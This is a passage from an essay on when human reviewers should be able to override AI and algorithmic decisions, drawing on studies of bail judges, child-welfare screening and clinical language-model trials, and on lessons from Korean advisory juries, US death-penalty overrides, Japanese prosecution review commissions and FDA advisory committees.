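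The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The 10% who outperformed the algorithm did so on both accuracy and fairness. They were much less likely than the other judges to have worked in law enforcement, but their demographics, politics and experience were similar, so a court couldn't have identified them by seniority.

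Overrides went better at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk reports, the system displayed a label that made investigation mandatory unless a supervisor agreed to waive it. After the system launched in 2016, a technical fault fed wrong data into some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked how the workers had responded to the wrong ones.

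Workers investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those given it by mistake. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, against about 30% of the others. Visits to the families suggest that they chose well, because social workers offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated and only 15% of the rest.

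The two findings are compatible. The judges had a working algorithm, while the call workers were correcting a broken one and could see the correct records in another system. The call workers were also experienced in screening calls without a score. Most of the errors were small, and De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test whether the workers would have improved on a correctly calculated score. Their study is good evidence for keeping people who can catch a technical failure, but it doesn't show that people should override a working model.

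The evidence on fairness is also mixed. Research cited in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) found that US judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool in Allegheny County did not significantly change racial gaps in who was investigated. An override can correct a model's bias or add the reviewer's own, so a test of reviewers should compare their overrides across groups as well as count how many were right.

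### What happens with language models

The general pattern has so far held for language models, although the tasks have changed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and pool experiments on generative AI, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the person or the AI, whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

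These averages cover very different tasks, and the comparison with AI alone comes from only 54 experiments. The review also includes only peer-reviewed work, which lags behind the models now in use. If models have improved faster than the people reviewing them, cases where the AI is the better judge should be more common now than these experiments suggest.

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a Google system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. The system drafted a diagnosis and a treatment plan, and an experienced physician could edit both before deciding whether to send the advice. The edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in 4 scenarios and reduced it in 13, so they helped in about a quarter of the scenarios where they made a difference, well below the half needed to break even.

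Physicians reviewed drafts by less experienced doctors in the same way and improved 12 of 60. These drafts had more room for improvement, since the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 53% of scenarios, compared with 82% for the AI system. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the set-up was unfamiliar to the physicians and that the results probably understate their ability. The comparison still suggests that a reviewer who is useful for checking junior staff may not be useful for checking a model, even when the task looks the same.

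In a trial at 16 Kenyan clinics, working clinicians used a language model whose advice they were free to disregard. The model checked their notes and raised a red alert when it classified something as wrong or harmful. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert review of 1,000 of these alerts. The experts rated about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the advice, partly followed 57.3% and disregarded the rest. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

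These responses did not lead to a detectable difference in patients' health. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the results were consistent with either a modest benefit or no effect. Because failure was rare in both groups, it is hard to tell how much the disregarded advice mattered.

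Anyone deciding whether a reviewer should be able to override a model needs to compare the results of the two together with those of the model alone. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) asked nine general cardiologists to assess 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Specialists who did not know which assessments had used the model found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with it and 24.3% of those made without it. The model therefore helped the cardiologists, but the trial had no group in which the model worked alone, so it does not show whether the cardiologists improved on the model's own assessments. A model can do better alone than with a physician. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% with a language model and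 74% without one, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians.

### Green's objection to human oversight policies

If people often override badly, a rule requiring human oversight may fail to help or even do harm. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents calling for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some protected the decision-maker's discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He found that the documents rarely cited evidence that people could provide this oversight, and that most research suggested they could not.

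He argues that such policies then make faulty tools easier to adopt. An agency can answer complaints that an algorithm is inaccurate or ignores important facts by pointing to the official who has the final say. If the tool causes harm, people blame that official, who did not choose it and may have little power to change how it works. The agency's leaders and the vendor, who made those choices, escape scrutiny.

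Green also criticises guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing it. The break-even calculation supports him, because pressing a reviewer to override more often will make decisions worse if she is usually wrong when she disagrees. If officials distrust an algorithm so much that they expect regular overrides, Green says they should improve it or stop using it.

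His alternative would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

His empirical claim needs some qualification because it describes what people do on average, and some judges beat the bail algorithm. His argument about blame is harder to answer because it would hold even if the reviewer were good at her job. A capable reviewer who sees one case at a time can't fix an algorithm built for the wrong purpose, but her presence can reassure people that somebody has dealt with the problem.

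### What a reviewer can add

The best reason to allow an override is that the reviewer has information the model lacks. In the cardiology trial, the model received two measurements of how well a patient's heart was pumping, but not the dates, and inferred that one of the measurements must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the patient's chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the two tests.

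Extra information can also mislead reviewers. Angelova and colleagues found that the better and worse judges used the facts available to the algorithm in very similar ways but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. An organisation should therefore specify which facts the model lacks would justify an override, and check that those facts predict the outcome. If a fact is useful and easy to record, it may be better to give it to the model.

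Another reason to involve people is that some disagreements are about values. In homelessness services, the official rule may give scarce housing to the most vulnerable household, while a caseworker wants to give it to the household that would benefit most. Counting either choice as an error would assume that the other is right. The cost ratio in the veto calculation is also a value judgement, because somebody has to decide how many wrong blocks to accept to prevent one harm.

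A value judgement that applies to every case belongs in the rule. If each reviewer decides for herself how much worse one kind of error is than the other, similar people will get different answers depending on who handles their file. Letting reviewers override the model in individual cases makes more sense where the right answer depends on circumstances that no general rule anticipated, such as an unusual hardship.

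Sometimes a person must take part because somebody has to be accountable for the result. Vedadi and colleagues designed their system to have a physician authorise its advice because medical regulation holds a licensed professional responsible for it. But accountability does not by itself make decisions more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

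A recommendation can also change whom people expect to blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail cases in which only some decisions came with an algorithmic recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, which Albright attributes to a change in the consequences judges face for making them. One plausible consequence is criticism if a released defendant commits a crime. If an organisation needs somebody to answer for a model, it could hold a senior manager responsible for choosing it and setting its threshold, without giving a junior reviewer the last word on each case.

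### Limiting the override

An organisation can also restrict when reviewers may override the model, for example by requiring proof. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested this with two small language models as reviewers. Each reviewed proposals that had to satisfy a fixed constraint first and then produce the best total result. Ali applied two rules to the same reviews. Under the broad rule, the reviewer's recommendation always took effect. Under the narrow rule, it took effect only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke the constraint and that its replacement did not. Software could check both claims.

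In the main task, each reviewer spoiled 85 of 96 correct proposals under the broad rule. The proof requirement prevented all of these errors, as its design guarantees, and still allowed the reviewers' successful repairs of proposals that broke the constraint. But it also stopped them from improving proposals that were acceptable but not the best. In a second task, choosing public projects, this lowered one reviewer's performance on such proposals by 51 percentage points and the other's by 87.5. The tasks were artificial, and people may not make the same mistakes. Even so, the experiment shows that the same reviewer can help or harm depending on what they must prove before overriding the model. A proof requirement suits checks against a written rule, such as a maximum dose, better than judgements of overall quality.

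Another option is to ration overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who can depart from the default a fixed number of times. She should use an override only when the gain exceeds what she could expect from saving it. Suppose she has one override and two cases left. If half of all cases offer no gain and the others offer 10 points on average, saving the override gains her 5 points on average, so she should use it now only for a gain above 5. When a few cases matter far more than the rest, she should be more patient.

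Rationing may discourage casual overrides, but the theoretical model assumes that the caseworker can recognise a real gain, and a budget doesn't help a reviewer who can't. A budget could also do harm when the scoring model breaks. The Allegheny workers faced many wrong scores at once, and they might have reached a monthly limit while the fault continued. A budget therefore needs an exception for suspected faults, and the reviewer needs a way to have the scoring model switched off.

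### Matching the authority to the situation

The five levels of formal authority, from comment to sole decision, suit different combinations of accuracy, information and cost.

| Situation | Suitable level | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The model is more accurate, the reviewer has no extra information, and mistakes are cheap to reverse. | Comment | Somebody uses the comments to look for recurring faults in the model. |
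| The reviewer sometimes spots a real problem, but is right in fewer than half of her disagreements. | Advice that must be answered | A person who can investigate the objection receives it. |
| The reviewer has relevant facts that the model lacks, and is right in most of the cases where she would override. | Advice that stands unless overruled with reasons | She records the fact that justifies the override. |
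| A missed harm costs far more than a wrong block. | Veto | The cost ratio exceeds the break-even figure for her actual false-alarm rate. |
| The reviewer decides better than the model even with its advice available, or the answer turns on a value judgement about one person's circumstances. | Sole decision | She has time to examine the case, and the person affected can appeal. |

The bail judges' records suggest that reviewers of the same rank may deserve different powers to override the model. But an organisation would need enough cases in which each reviewer disagreed with the model to tell skill from luck.

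The right level can also change when the model does. If the model in the first example improved from 90% to 95% accuracy while the reviewer stayed at 80%, she would be right in 17% of their disagreements instead of 31%. With 2% of outputs harmful, the break-even cost ratio for her veto would rise from about 110 to about 230. An organisation should therefore repeat the test whenever it replaces the model or gives the reviewer new information.

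## Setting the rule for disagreement: evidence from advisory juries

Few organisations that use AI have recorded enough disagreements between reviewers and decision-makers to compare different levels of formal authority, but courts have. Judges in South Korea can reject a jury's verdict, as judges in some American states could in death-penalty cases until recently. Each rejection leaves a public record. In these systems the jury is the reviewer and the judge is the decision-maker.

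### How a Korean jury advises its judges

South Korea has held jury trials for serious crimes since 2008, if the defendant asks for one and the court agrees. The constitution guarantees trial by a qualified judge, and for that reason, according to Eum, in *Citizen Participatory Trials in South Korea*, the jury's verdict does not bind the court. Lee (2009), in *Getting Citizens Involved*, describes the procedure:

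1. Five, seven or nine jurors hear the evidence alongside three judges. The presiding judge then summarises the charges, the law and each side's arguments.
2. The jurors retire without the judges and try to reach a unanimous verdict. If a majority of them wish, they may ask to hear the judges' opinion.
3. If they cannot agree unanimously, they must hear the judges' opinion. The judges may discuss the case but may not say "guilty" or "not guilty". The jurors then vote without the judges, and a simple majority is enough.
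4. If the jurors convict, they discuss the sentence with the judges and give their opinions on it.
5. The judges decide on guilt and sentence. The presiding judge must tell the defendant what the jury's verdict was, explain any departure from it, and record the departure in the written judgment.

A judge who follows the jury does not have to give such an explanation. Lee expected this difference to make judges reluctant to depart from a verdict, especially because the losing side is likely to appeal and a higher court can examine the discrepancy.

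### What the agreement rate hides

Judges and juries agreed on 91.4% of verdicts in the first three years, according to *Judge‐Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2013). *Judge-Jury Interaction in Deliberation* (Lee and Woo, 2016) reports 92.8% agreement for all 1,464 jury trials to the end of 2014. Shin Jong-cheol, of the legal newspaper LawFact, reports 93.1% for 2008 to 2016, from Supreme Court data.

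In 97 of the 105 disagreements up to 2014, the jury acquitted and the judges convicted. *Legal decisions of jurors and judges*, a study of 160 judgments from 2008 to 2022 in which the court departed from the jury, found that this kind of disagreement predominated whatever the crime or the disputed issue.

The uphold rate therefore depends heavily on what the jury advised. In the figures from Kim and colleagues, juries and judges both convicted in 70.3% of verdicts and both acquitted in 21.1%. The jury alone acquitted in 7.4%, and the judges alone acquitted in 1.2%. From these we can work out how often the judges followed each kind of advice:

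- jury convicts: 70.3 / (70.3 + 1.2) = 98%
- jury acquits: 21.1 / (21.1 + 7.4) = 74%

Even 74% may overstate the juries' influence, because the figure depends on how one counts trials with several charges. Han and Park report in *Citizen Participation in Criminal Trials of Korea* that in the first four years judges acquitted on the major charges in 48 trials, and in 50 trials convicted a defendant whom the jury had acquitted.

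### Deference, easy cases or persuasion

Judges and juries might agree because the judges defer, because most cases are easy, or because the judges have persuaded the jurors.

Easy cases explain some of the agreement. A Korean defendant who confesses can still have a jury, and Han and Park counted 167 confessions among the first 574 jury trials. Judges departed from the jury in 54 of the 574. If none of those 54 involved a confession, agreement in the 407 contested trials was 87%, compared with 91% overall.

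An older American study shows how often judges and juries agree without deference. For *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided without a jury. The juries' verdicts were binding, so the judges had no decision of their own to adjust to match the jury's. They agreed with the jury about 78% of the time. Deference could explain the nine-point gap between this rate and the 87% in Korea, but Korean and American juries also hear different cases.

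Kim and colleagues found that neither the strength nor the complexity of the evidence had a systematic effect on how often judges and juries disagreed. This suggests that easy cases don't fully explain their agreement, since harder cases should then have produced more disagreement. At every level of evidence, judges were more likely than juries to convict. Judges may need less proof, in which case the two would disagree more about the threshold for conviction than about the facts.

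The judges can speak to the jurors before the final vote, so they have a chance to persuade them. Lee and Woo studied this persuasion with shadow juries, groups of citizens who sat through 38 real trials and deliberated in parallel with the real jury. When a shadow jury needed the judges' opinion, one of the trial judges came to its room, as would happen with the real jurors.

In one assault case, the shadow jurors doubted a pregnant woman's account of how she was injured, partly because she had been drinking. The judge asked whether their doubt was reasonable and told them that nobody could prove guilt with total certainty when only two people were present. One juror conceded that the group had applied the presumption of innocence too rigidly, and the judge replied that jurors tend to do that. He had obeyed the rule, since he never said that the defendant was guilty, but his comments made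 his opinion clear.

Such conversations can't explain most of the agreement, though. In the first four years, 470 of the 574 juries were unanimous on every charge, which left 104 that may have had to hear the judges. Even if the judges had persuaded all 104, they would still have agreed with 416 of the 470 unanimous juries, or 89%. Conversations could explain more of the agreement than this suggests, because some of the unanimous juries may have asked for the judges' opinion or become unanimous only after hearing it.

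Judges' deference to juries is harder to isolate. Judges acquitted on the major charges in 8.4% of jury trials and 3.3% of comparable trials without a jury, so juries may have moved some judges towards acquittal. But defendants choose whether to have a jury, and those with a good defence may be keener to do so.

Agreement also varies between courts. Shin reports that judges in Cheongju followed the jury in all 66 trials over nine years, while those in Daejeon followed it in 137 of 161. Daejeon had 24 disagreements, compared with about 11 expected at the national rate, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Judges in the two cities may differ in how readily they defer, or they may hear different kinds of cases.

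Judges also overrule unanimous juries. In the 160 judgments from 2008 to 2022, the overruled juries were more often unanimous than split on most kinds of issue, but in sexual-offence cases they were more often split. About four juries in five are unanimous, so a split jury may still be more likely to be overruled than a unanimous one.

The most likely explanation is that judges and juries usually agree because they have heard the same evidence, and that juries lead to some additional acquittals when the judge is undecided. A direct test would have judges record and seal a provisional verdict before the jury reports.

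Judges also influence which cases a jury hears. Of the 1,430 requests for a jury that Korean courts had dealt with by the end of 2011, the courts excluded 274 and defendants withdrew 582. *Practical Proposals to Activate the Public Participation Trial System* (2024) finds that requests have held steady while exclusions and withdrawals have increased, so juries hear fewer trials. The agreement rate can be above 90% even while the adviser's role is shrinking, which is one more reason to count the cases that never reach a reviewer.

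### How an appeal standard strengthened the advice

Korean prosecutors can appeal against an acquittal, and the appeal court has no jury. Lee warned in 2009 that the jurors' work could become useless if appeal judges simply retried the facts. Cho reports in *High Acquittal Rate in Citizen Participation Trials Leads to Abuse in Sexual Crime Cases* that from 2008 to 2019, prosecutors appealed against 48.6% of judgments in jury trials and 28.6% in ordinary trials.

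The Supreme Court responded in March 2010 with a rule for unanimous jury acquittals. If the trial judges adopted the verdict because it matched their own view of the evidence, an appeal court should not overturn the judgment unless new evidence clearly and convincingly contradicts it.

In July 2024 the Court extended this protection to an appeal court's decision whether to hear new evidence. The prosecution had accused a man of taking 2.4 billion won from an investor by falsely promising to buy trucks with it. The case depended on whether the investor was telling the truth. All seven jurors voted to acquit, and the trial judges agreed. The appeal court heard the investor again, along with the investor's spouse and two other witnesses, then believed the investor and convicted the man. The Supreme Court of Korea (2024) set the conviction aside. It found no good reason why the prosecution could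 not have called the new witnesses at the trial, and thought their evidence was mostly repetitive or about side issues. It held that an appeal court should hear more evidence after such an acquittal only in exceptional cases where the need is clear.

Part of its reasoning is specific to criminal law. A court may convict only if no reasonable doubt remains. If every juror has watched the witnesses, discussed the case and ended up unconvinced, that is good evidence that a reasonable doubt exists.

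The Court still described the verdict as advisory, and trial judges may still reject a unanimous acquittal. But if a judge accepts one, the judgment is now difficult to overturn. A judge who rejects it must explain why and loses that protection. This gives judges more reason to follow the jury's advice, but it does not protect the verdict of a jury that the judge has overruled, and the jurors have no remedy.

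It is doubtful that the 2010 ruling changed what trial judges did. Han and Park report that judges overruled 6 jury acquittals in 2009, 13 in 2010 and 24 in 2011. The number of jury trials was also rising fast, so overruled acquittals as a share of jury trials are more informative. That share was 10.9% in 2008, 6.3% in 2009, 8.0% in 2010 and 9.5% in 2011. If the ruling made trial judges more deferential, the effect did not appear in the first two years.

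According to Lee and Woo, a committee that assessed the first five years recommended going further by requiring judges to respect a verdict unless it was clearly contrary to the constitution or statute, and by requiring three-quarters of the jurors to agree on a verdict. Verdicts nonetheless remain advisory. In *Bus Driver Acquitted in Jury Trial Over Passenger's Fatal Accident* (2026), Kim Eun-jin reports that a court acquitted a driver whose bus had run over a passenger, although four of seven jurors had voted to convict. The court reasoned that the passenger had already got off and was walking on the pavement before falling under the bus, which a driver could not ordinarily foresee, and that the driver had to look the other way because two lanes were merging. These reasons are specific enough for someone who disagrees to contest them.

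### "Great weight" in Florida and no stated weight in Alabama

Florida and Alabama both used advisory juries in death penalty sentencing. After convicting a defendant of a capital crime, the jury heard further evidence and recommended either death or life imprisonment. The judge could reject that recommendation, and American lawyers call such a rejection a "judicial override".

In *Tedder v. State* (1975), Florida's Supreme Court held that judges must give the jury's sentencing recommendation "great weight". A judge could impose death after a jury had recommended life only if the facts favouring death were so clear that "virtually no reasonable person could differ".

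Alabama law required the judge only to consider the jury's recommendation. A jury voted 7 to 5 to spare Louise Harris, who was convicted over the killing of her husband, but the judge sentenced her to death. In *Harris v. Alabama* (1995), she argued that the Constitution required something like Florida's standard. The US Supreme Court disagreed 8 to 1, reasoning that a state that could let a judge choose the sentence alone could also have the judge consult a jury and decide how much weight to give its advice.

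According to the opinions in *Harris*, Alabama judges had imposed death 47 times when the jury recommended life, and life 5 times when the jury recommended death. Justice Stevens's dissent gave figures for Florida from 1972 to early 1992, when judges overrode juries to impose death 134 times and to impose life about 51 times. Stevens attributed the pattern to the political pressure judges face when they have to win elections. That may well be part of the explanation, although Korean judges, who are not elected, also overrule juries mostly in the harsher direction.

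The majority replied that the counts could not show how much the juries mattered, because nobody knew how many judges who followed a recommended life sentence would have imposed death without the recommendation. The evidence from Korea has the same gap.

In a dissent in *Woodward v. Alabama* (2013), Justice Sotomayor listed, by decade, the cases in which judges had imposed a death sentence after a jury recommended life.

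| Period | Florida | Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 89 | 30 |
| 1990s | 26 | 44 |
| 2000 to 2013 | 0 | 26 |

Florida's judges, unlike Alabama's, stopped overruling juries after their state's Supreme Court began applying the "great weight" rule more strictly. The rule dates from 1975, but Florida's judges still overruled juries 89 times in the following decade. In *Cochran v. State* (1989), the court noted that it had affirmed 11 of 15 death sentences imposed against a jury's recommendation in 1984 and 1985, but only 2 of 11 in 1986 and 1987. The wording of the rule had stayed the same, so trial judges presumably overruled juries less because they expected to lose on appeal.

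Alabama shows that requiring judges to give reasons may achieve little by itself. In *Ex parte Taylor* (2001), the state's Supreme Court required judges to give specific reasons for how they had treated the jury's recommendation, but it set a less demanding standard than *Tedder*. Judges continued to overrule juries, though less often than in the 1990s. The new requirement may not have caused that decline, because death sentences were becoming rarer across the country.

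The Florida system ended for a different reason. In *Hurst v. Florida* (2016), the jury had recommended death by 7 votes to 5 and the judge had followed the recommendation. The US Supreme Court still struck down the procedure, because Florida had the judge find the facts that made a defendant eligible for the death penalty, and the Constitution requires a jury to find them. The jury's recommendation did not meet that requirement. So where a law requires a particular person or body to make a decision, having them only give advice does not satisfy the law, even if the official decision-maker almost always follows it.

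Florida responded by allowing judges to impose life after a jury recommends death, but not the reverse. Alabama abolished judicial override in 2017, making the jury's sentence binding, but left existing death sentences in place.

### Telling reviewers that somebody else decides

A Mississippi prosecutor told jurors considering a death sentence that their decision was not final, because the state's Supreme Court would automatically review it. The jurors imposed the sentence, but the US Supreme Court overturned it in *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985). The Court held that a death sentence cannot rest on the decision of jurors who have been led to believe that the responsibility lies elsewhere.

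The Court feared that such jurors would take less care. It also thought that jurors who were unsure about death might vote for it anyway to show how strongly they condemned the crime, trusting the appeal judges to correct them if they went too far. But appeal judges tend to presume that a jury's sentence is right. Jurors and judges would then be relying on each other, as British health professionals and benefits officials did in the "decision gap" that Harrington described. The Court did not measure how jurors behaved, but its reasoning matches the prediction in Aghion and Tirole's model that people put in less effort when they expect somebody else to decide.

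In *Dugger v. Adams* (1989), the Court later limited the rule to statements that misdescribe the jury's role under local law. A state with an advisory jury may therefore tell jurors that their role is advisory. A designer who tells reviewers the same may make them less careful. Exaggerating the weight of their advice is deceptive, and reviewers will see through it after a few cases. It is better to give the advice a definite consequence and tell reviewers exactly what it is. "Your objection stops this letter unless the head of the unit overrules it in writing" is more motivating than "your views will be taken into account", and it is easier to check.

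### Reasons in every case, or a second vote

Rule 39(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets American federal judges use an advisory jury in civil cases where neither side has a right to a jury. Rule 52(a) then requires the judge to set out findings of fact and conclusions of law, whether or not they match the verdict. An appeals court reviews the judge's findings rather than the jury's. Agreeing with the jury saves the judge no work, so the procedure does not push judges towards the jury's answer as the Korean one does.

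Japan's Prosecution Review Commissions, which date from 1948, consist of 11 citizens chosen by lot who review prosecutors' decisions not to charge a suspect. Until 2009, prosecutors had to reconsider if a commission recommended a charge, but they could refuse again. Since May 2009, a second recommendation has been binding. If at least 8 of the 11 members call for a charge and the prosecutors still decline, the commission reviews the case again. In this second review, it must have a legal adviser and must let the prosecutors explain their decision. If at least 8 members again vote for a charge, a court appoints lawyers to prosecute the case.

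Commissions have used this power rarely, and courts have convicted in only a few of the cases. Those acquitted include the politician Ichiro Ozawa and three former executives of the company that ran the Fukushima nuclear plant. Japanese prosecutors usually bring charges only when they are nearly certain of a conviction, so citizens who think that a court should hear more doubtful cases will lose more of them. The acquittals therefore do not necessarily show, as critics may claim, that the prosecutors were right. Commissions can also only open a case, and judges still decide the outcome.

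The second vote lets commission members hear the prosecutors' reply before making a binding decision, so they are less likely to act on a misunderstanding. It also gives prosecutors a reason to take the first recommendation seriously, because they could lose control of the case if they answer it poorly. An organisation that is nervous about giving reviewers a veto could copy this by requiring an answer to a reviewer's first objection and an independent investigation if the reviewer objects again.

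### What a duty to give reasons does

Such a duty can change decisions partly because writing takes effort, so a decision-maker who only mildly disagrees will often let the reviewer's answer stand. This is useful if the reviewer is usually right, because it discourages casual overruling but still allows serious objections. If she is usually wrong when the two disagree, more of her mistakes will go uncorrected.

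Decision-makers who have to answer an argument also have to read it, and some will change their minds when they do. A designer can encourage this by asking them to reply to the reviewer's main point rather than give a general justification of the decision. The Korean court's explanation in the bus case would count as such a reply, but a statement like "we considered the panel's view and reached a different conclusion" would not.

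The strongest effect probably comes from having someone else read the reasons. Florida's experience suggests that decision-makers respond more to the chance of reversal than to the instruction. An appeal body needs a standard for judging the reasons and must apply it often enough for decision-makers to notice.

Publishing disagreements also has a drawback. Han and Park worry that two conflicting judgments on the same case will lower public confidence in the courts, which juries were supposed to raise. An organisation that overrules its reviewers may have the same fear. It could reduce disagreements by choosing better reviewers or following them more often, but it could also do so by pressuring reviewers to agree, which would defeat the purpose of consulting them.

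### Choosing the rule

The court systems differ on five points that the designer of any advisory review has to settle.

| Choice | Option that leaves the decision-maker freer | Option that gives the advice more force | Risk of the stronger option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated weight | "Consider the advice." | "Follow it unless no reasonable person could agree." | The reviewer's errors stand unless they are glaring. |
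| Reasons | None, or the same reasons in every case | Written reasons only for departing from the advice | Busy decision-makers follow bad advice to save time. |
| Appeal standard | The appeal body decides afresh. | The appeal body protects decisions that follow the advice. | Errors that the reviewer and decision-maker share are harder to correct. |
| Order of opinions | The decision-maker speaks before the reviewer has finished. | The reviewer records a view before hearing the decision-maker's. | The reviewer may lack facts or legal knowledge that the decision-maker has. |
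| Direction | The decision-maker may overrule either answer. | The decision-maker may overrule only towards the safer answer. | An overcautious reviewer can block good outcomes. |

The direction in which a decision-maker may overrule reviewers deserves more attention than it usually gets. A rule that let Korean judges depart from a jury only to acquit would have blocked 97 of their 105 departures up to 2014. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, which is the same question raised by the break-even cost ratio for a veto. If a reviewer's objection protects someone from serious harm, the designer can let the decision-maker add protection freely but require a second signature to remove it.

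The Korean procedure suggests a compromise on the order in which the reviewer and the decision-maker give their opinions. The reviewer first answers alone, then hears from the decision-maker on points of law or fact, and then gives a final answer. The organisation should keep both answers. If the final answer nearly always moves towards the decision-maker's, the decision-maker may be correcting the reviewer's misunderstandings or wearing the reviewer down. Checking a sample of their conversations should show which.

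### Where courts are a poor guide to AI review

In the first four years of Korea's advisory jury system, jurors deliberated for an average of 98 minutes per case, after hearing the witnesses in person. A person reviewing a model's outputs may have a minute for each. A unanimous answer from seven people who have closely examined the evidence justifies a strong presumption in its favour, but one person's quick objection does not. An organisation that wants to protect its reviewers' objections the way Korea protects jury verdicts could have several people independently assess the serious ones.

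Jurors also have little to gain or lose from their verdict. The court picks them at random, they serve once, and their careers don't depend on pleasing the judge. A reviewer who works for the decision-maker has to deal with him again the next day, and may stop raising objections he tends to reject. This would raise her uphold rate even though she had less influence.

Unlike jurors, people who review AI decisions also usually have more relevant expertise than the person who can overrule them. A judge knows more law than the jurors and has heard the same witnesses, so there is an obvious reason to let the judge overrule them. A manager who overrules a doctor or a security engineer may understand the question less well than they do. The "great weight" rule is better justified in such a case than it was in a Florida courtroom, provided that the specialist's objection concerns her specialty.

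The greatest difference is that court decisions can be appealed. Florida's standard began to matter when a higher court enforced it, and the Korean protection for unanimous acquittals consists entirely of instructions to appeal courts. Most decisions made with AI have no comparable appeal process, and many of the people affected never learn that a reviewer objected. If an organisation copies only the duty to give reasons, those reasons could go unread. It would also have to appoint somebody outside the decision-maker's control to examine a sample of the overruled objections, with the power to reverse the decisions.

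The number of departures limits how fully the decision-maker can explain each one. Korean courts held 1,464 jury trials in seven years and had to explain 105 departures. If the 10,000 outputs in the earlier worked example were one day's work, the decision-maker would have to explain 180 departures a day. Writing individual reasons is realistic for decisions about a model's release or a person's liberty. For routine outputs, the decision-maker could choose from a short list of reasons, and an auditor could check whether the chosen reason fits the case.

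## Making an organisation answer its advisory board

Once a Korean court agrees to a jury trial, it has to hear the jury, and the charges determine what the jurors must answer. Standing advisory boards seldom have such guarantees. The organisation that receives the advice usually decides when to consult the board, what to ask it, who sits on it and whether to make its advice public, so it can weaken the board without overruling it.

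### How often the FDA follows its committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may go on sale, has a long public record of agreeing and disagreeing with its advisers. It has 31 standing advisory committees, made up mostly of outside scientists and doctors, which meet in public and usually vote. For drugs, the agency has complete discretion over whether to consult a committee and whether to follow its advice, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

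Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined 376 FDA advisory committee meetings from 2008 to 2015 that included a vote. The FDA's final action went against the committee in 22% of them, or about 83. The agency was stricter than its advisers in three-quarters of those cases, for instance by turning down a product they favoured, and more lenient in the rest.

The agency was more likely to disagree with a divided committee than with a united one. It may treat a lopsided vote as better evidence, or close votes may happen in hard cases, where any two groups of experts could differ. Media coverage and members' conflicts of interest were not associated with disagreement. Reporting a board's vote count gives the decision-maker more information than a single agreed statement, but it also makes a split board easier to disregard.

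In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) studied drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They found that the FDA acted in line with 88% of votes, and that when it departed from one it was usually more lenient. This appears to conflict with the finding about strictness mostly because Zhang and colleagues followed each decision for a year, while Daval and colleagues also checked what had happened by November 2022. Daval and colleagues' figures for new drugs show both results, depending on which follow-up date is used.

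| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, and the FDA had approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Committee against, and the FDA had not approved | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was the stricter side | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

The second column leaves out eight votes that a later vote replaced. Most of the FDA's apparent strictness was delay, since it eventually approved nearly every drug its advisers supported. It also approved a third of those they opposed. Anyone calculating a board's uphold rate therefore has to set a date in advance for checking the outcome.

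An approval that comes years after a negative vote may reflect new evidence rather than an overruling of the committee. The median time to approval was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one. But the advisers rarely saw the new evidence. The FDA eventually granted approval after 26 of the 66 negative votes, and it had asked the committee to vote again in only six of those cases. All six committees then voted yes. The agency may have asked again only where it expected a yes, but the six votes show that committees can change their minds when they see new evidence.

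The 88% has the same weakness as the agreement rate for Korean juries, since the agency might have reached the same answer anyway. Daval and colleagues also raise the possibility that the agency arranges the meeting to favour the answer it wants, which is hardly a concern with a jury.

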